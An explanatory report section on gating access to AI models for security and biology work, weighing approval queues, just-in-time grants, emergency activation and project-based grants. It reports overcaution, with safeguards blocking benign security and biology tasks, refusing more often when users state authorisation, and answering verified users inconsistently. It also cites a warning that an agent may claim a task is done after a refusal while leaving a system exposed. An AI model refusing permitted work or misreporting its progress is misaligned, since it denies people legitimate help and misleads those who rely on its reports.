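Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though Red Team decisions are running late. These targets suggest that it designed its reviews for joining a programme rather than for starting each task. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application. A penetration tester could therefore start sorting vulnerabilities within days, though she couldn't yet get help developing exploits.

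Customers who use Claude through a cloud company get Mythos models about five business days after approval. Some also have to complete a form and accept an offer in the cloud company's marketplace. This delay is minor for a grant that lasts for years but too long for a task that lasts a day.

Reviews can take much less time than the target. In spring 2026 the researcher behind AppSec Santa, a software security newsletter, asked Claude to help analyse a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that looked for logins to AI coding tools, including Claude Code. Claude's safeguards blocked the request. The researcher applied to the Cyber Verification Program at noon and got approval at 3:27 p.m., well within the two business days Anthropic had promised. Claude then answered essentially the same question.

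The applicant had published work that Anthropic could check, and the programme had a single level of access and few members at the time. This one quick decision is therefore little evidence about the queue in December. But even a wait this short would be awkward if it came before every task. At 3 hours 27 minutes each, twenty tasks a year would mean 69 hours of waiting, more than eight working days.

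techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a worse fit between the process and the work. The author, a senior engineer, asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product he was working on. It found a problem with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting several business days, sending an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, all without a guarantee of approval.

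He is partly wrong about retention, because an organisation with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. His main complaint is stronger, because Anthropic tells customers they don't need the programme to review code and patch known issues, so the block looks like a classifier error. A quicker application form would be a poor remedy, since filling it in could take longer than the fix.

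The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that biologists' harmless requests triggered Fable 5's safeguards before the August update, and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. A task-bound grant that expired at a fixed time could interrupt someone who had permission in the same way.

Approval doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, security professionals complain that verified users can send the same request on different days and get a full answer, a cautious summary or a refusal. The friction formula doesn't account for this inconsistency. A team with standing grants can lose hours to refusals even if it has no forms to fill in.

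#### Telling the model about the permission

A user might try to avoid an application by explaining in the prompt that the work is authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on three models, using 2,390 legitimate defensive prompts from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. That figure includes vague answers that avoided useful detail.

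The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote the refused prompts to remove those statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the difference didn't arise only because people mention their permission when a request is more sensitive. The models may have treated claims of permission as a sign of a trick.

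The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But anyone can still type that they have permission, so a task-bound grant has to reach the safeguards through the account or another channel the developer can verify. Otherwise, the grant might make the model more suspicious.

#### Moving the work elsewhere

People who find the process too slow can use another model. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models, which they can run without approval. If the company in the example moved 200 of its 1,000 tasks to such a model, its exposure under the developer's programme would fall by a fifth. The overall risk would not necessarily fall, because the developer could not monitor the work that had moved.

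Faster approval wouldn't bring all of this work back. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, said his firm searches for vulnerabilities on its own systems to keep the material under its control. An undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a firm may not want to send it to a developer under any kind of grant. Hugging Face also considered it an advantage that the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, never left its systems.

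### Temporary access in ordinary computing

System administrators have faced the same choice for years. An account that can change every server is useful in an emergency but dangerous if stolen. One answer is just-in-time access, in which administrators get extra permissions for a particular task and lose them afterwards.

Google's staff have no access to systems by default, and any access they get is temporary, according to Google Cloud. They can't see customer data unless another person approves the request. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* adds that a request for production access needs a business justification as well as an approver.

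Google also acknowledges that it may not be able to remove all standing access, because the engineers who keep its services running have to be able to repair them. Its engineers have tried to reduce the need for personal access by having people make changes through automated tools that allow only predictable, controlled actions. This approach resembles a product that scans code and returns a patch. The tools work well for routine changes, but someone still has to deal with problems their designers didn't foresee.

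In a survey of 500 US practitioners by CyberArk, which sells tools for managing access, only 1% of organisations had adopted just-in-time access, according to Security MEA's *Only 1% of Organizations Have Adopted Just-in-Time Privileged Access*. NHIMG's *Just in time privilege models expose the real limits of standing access* cites a CyberArk study in which 91% said that at least half of their privileged access was always on.

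These figures measure how many companies use temporary access, not whether those companies have fewer break-ins. CyberArk also benefits if readers conclude that their own companies are behind. Even so, a figure as low as 1% suggests that temporary access is hard to introduce or that most companies don't think it is worth the trouble. An AI developer that required temporary access for every customer would be asking many of them to follow a practice they haven't adopted for their own servers.

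*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separating an agent's lasting identity from its authority to act, which a system issues only after checking the user, the rules and the proposed action. But the paper finds no widely adopted vocabulary for stating a human-approved purpose in a form that other systems can enforce. Software can therefore end the engineer's access at 6 p.m. far more reliably than it can limit the engineer's work to one flaw.

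### Hybrid grants

The developer can still take its time deciding whom to trust, then decide quickly when to open access. The best combination depends on how urgent the work is and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Kind of work | Suitable arrangement | When access closes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday defence | Standing eligibility, activated by the user | After several hours |
| Responding to an attack | Emergency activation, reviewed afterwards | After a day, unless someone extends it |
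| Authorised penetration test | Activation by the person who authorises the test | When the test ends |
| Open-ended vulnerability research | A grant for a project and a small team | After about three months, with renewal |
| High-risk biology | A grant for a project the developer has checked | When the project ends or changes |

#### Short activations

Under standing eligibility, the developer vets the hospital once, and the hospital names the engineers who may activate access. When an engineer needs access, she touches her security key, chooses a project, types one sentence about the task and immediately gets access for eight hours. If each activation takes two minutes, 1,000 activations a year take 50 people a total of 33 hours, or 40 minutes each. The company gets the full 98% reduction in exposure with almost no waiting.

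OpenAI already has the standing approval and the switch, so it would mainly need to add a timer and ask for a reason. The reason wouldn't have to convince anybody in advance, but a reviewer could later check whether the engineer's requests matched it. Typing a one-sentence reason might be annoying when a flaw takes only ten minutes to check, but much less so than filing a new application.

Agents need more care because a job may outlast the access window. Campbell and colleagues warn that after a refusal, an agent can report that it has finished while leaving a system exposed. The software should warn the engineer before access closes and let her extend it once. If nobody responds, the agent should stop and record what it hasn't done.

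A company can also check what an agent does during the access window. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to run Codex in "auto-review" mode, in which an automated reviewer evaluates actions that need elevated permissions and can block destructive ones. This spares engineers from approving every step, but it doesn't establish whether they should have had the exemption.

#### Emergency access

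In an emergency, the engineer gets access immediately and somebody reviews it afterwards. The hospital's security manager should get an alert at once, because a thief using the engineer's account would also choose the option with no wait. The manager could phone the engineer and close the access within minutes if the engineer had not requested it.

Emergency activations have to be reviewed even when everything went well. Otherwise, people will use them whenever the normal route is slow. If 5% of the 1,000 tasks are emergencies, a reviewer would have 50 to examine in a year, few enough to compare each with the incident records. A team that declares 500 emergencies probably has a problem with its ordinary process.

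Emergency access should cover the tasks responders need, such as analysing malware and reconstructing an intrusion, but it needn't include everything the team can do in a planned test. Hugging Face also recommends having a capable model vetted and ready on the defender's own infrastructure. This is a sensible backup if the commercial service refuses or fails, but the developer can't review what happens there, so the hospital would have to keep its own records.

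#### Tests, research and biology projects

A penetration test usually has a start date, an end date and someone who authorises it. That person could activate the testers' exemption for the same dates when approving the test. The testers wouldn't have to wait for a second decision, and the exemption would expire when their permission to test does. This guards against forgotten access and careless mistakes, but not against a company that approves tests on systems it doesn't own.

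Vulnerability research suits a longer grant because researchers can't predict where a lead will take them. Suppose ten of the 50 people need continuous access and renew it every three months, while the other 40 use eight-hour windows. Exposure is 87,600 + 6,400, or 94,000 person-hours, which is 79% below year-round access for everyone. The ten researchers submit a total of 40 renewal requests a year. The company can monitor them more closely, since most of its remaining exposure comes from this small group.

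A careful check of each project most suits high-risk biology, because no patch can undo a dangerous answer. Biology projects also tend to last longer than security tasks. A two-week review adds about 4% to the length of a year-long project, but it would make a one-day security task pointless.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes something similar for specialised biology models. It divides the models into four levels of risk and would require a specific, verified project only at the highest. To verify the project, the provider would check funding documents and institutional oversight, or contact a colleague who knows the plans. At the level below, the provider would verify only the user's identity, scientific background and reason for access.

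Their proposal covers how a user gets access and says less about when it should end. Adding an end date would be easy if the provider has already seen a grant document with one, but harder for a small laboratory without formal funding. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions. Repeating the check for every experiment would further disadvantage small laboratories. They could more easily manage one review for the whole project, with another only if the project's aims change.
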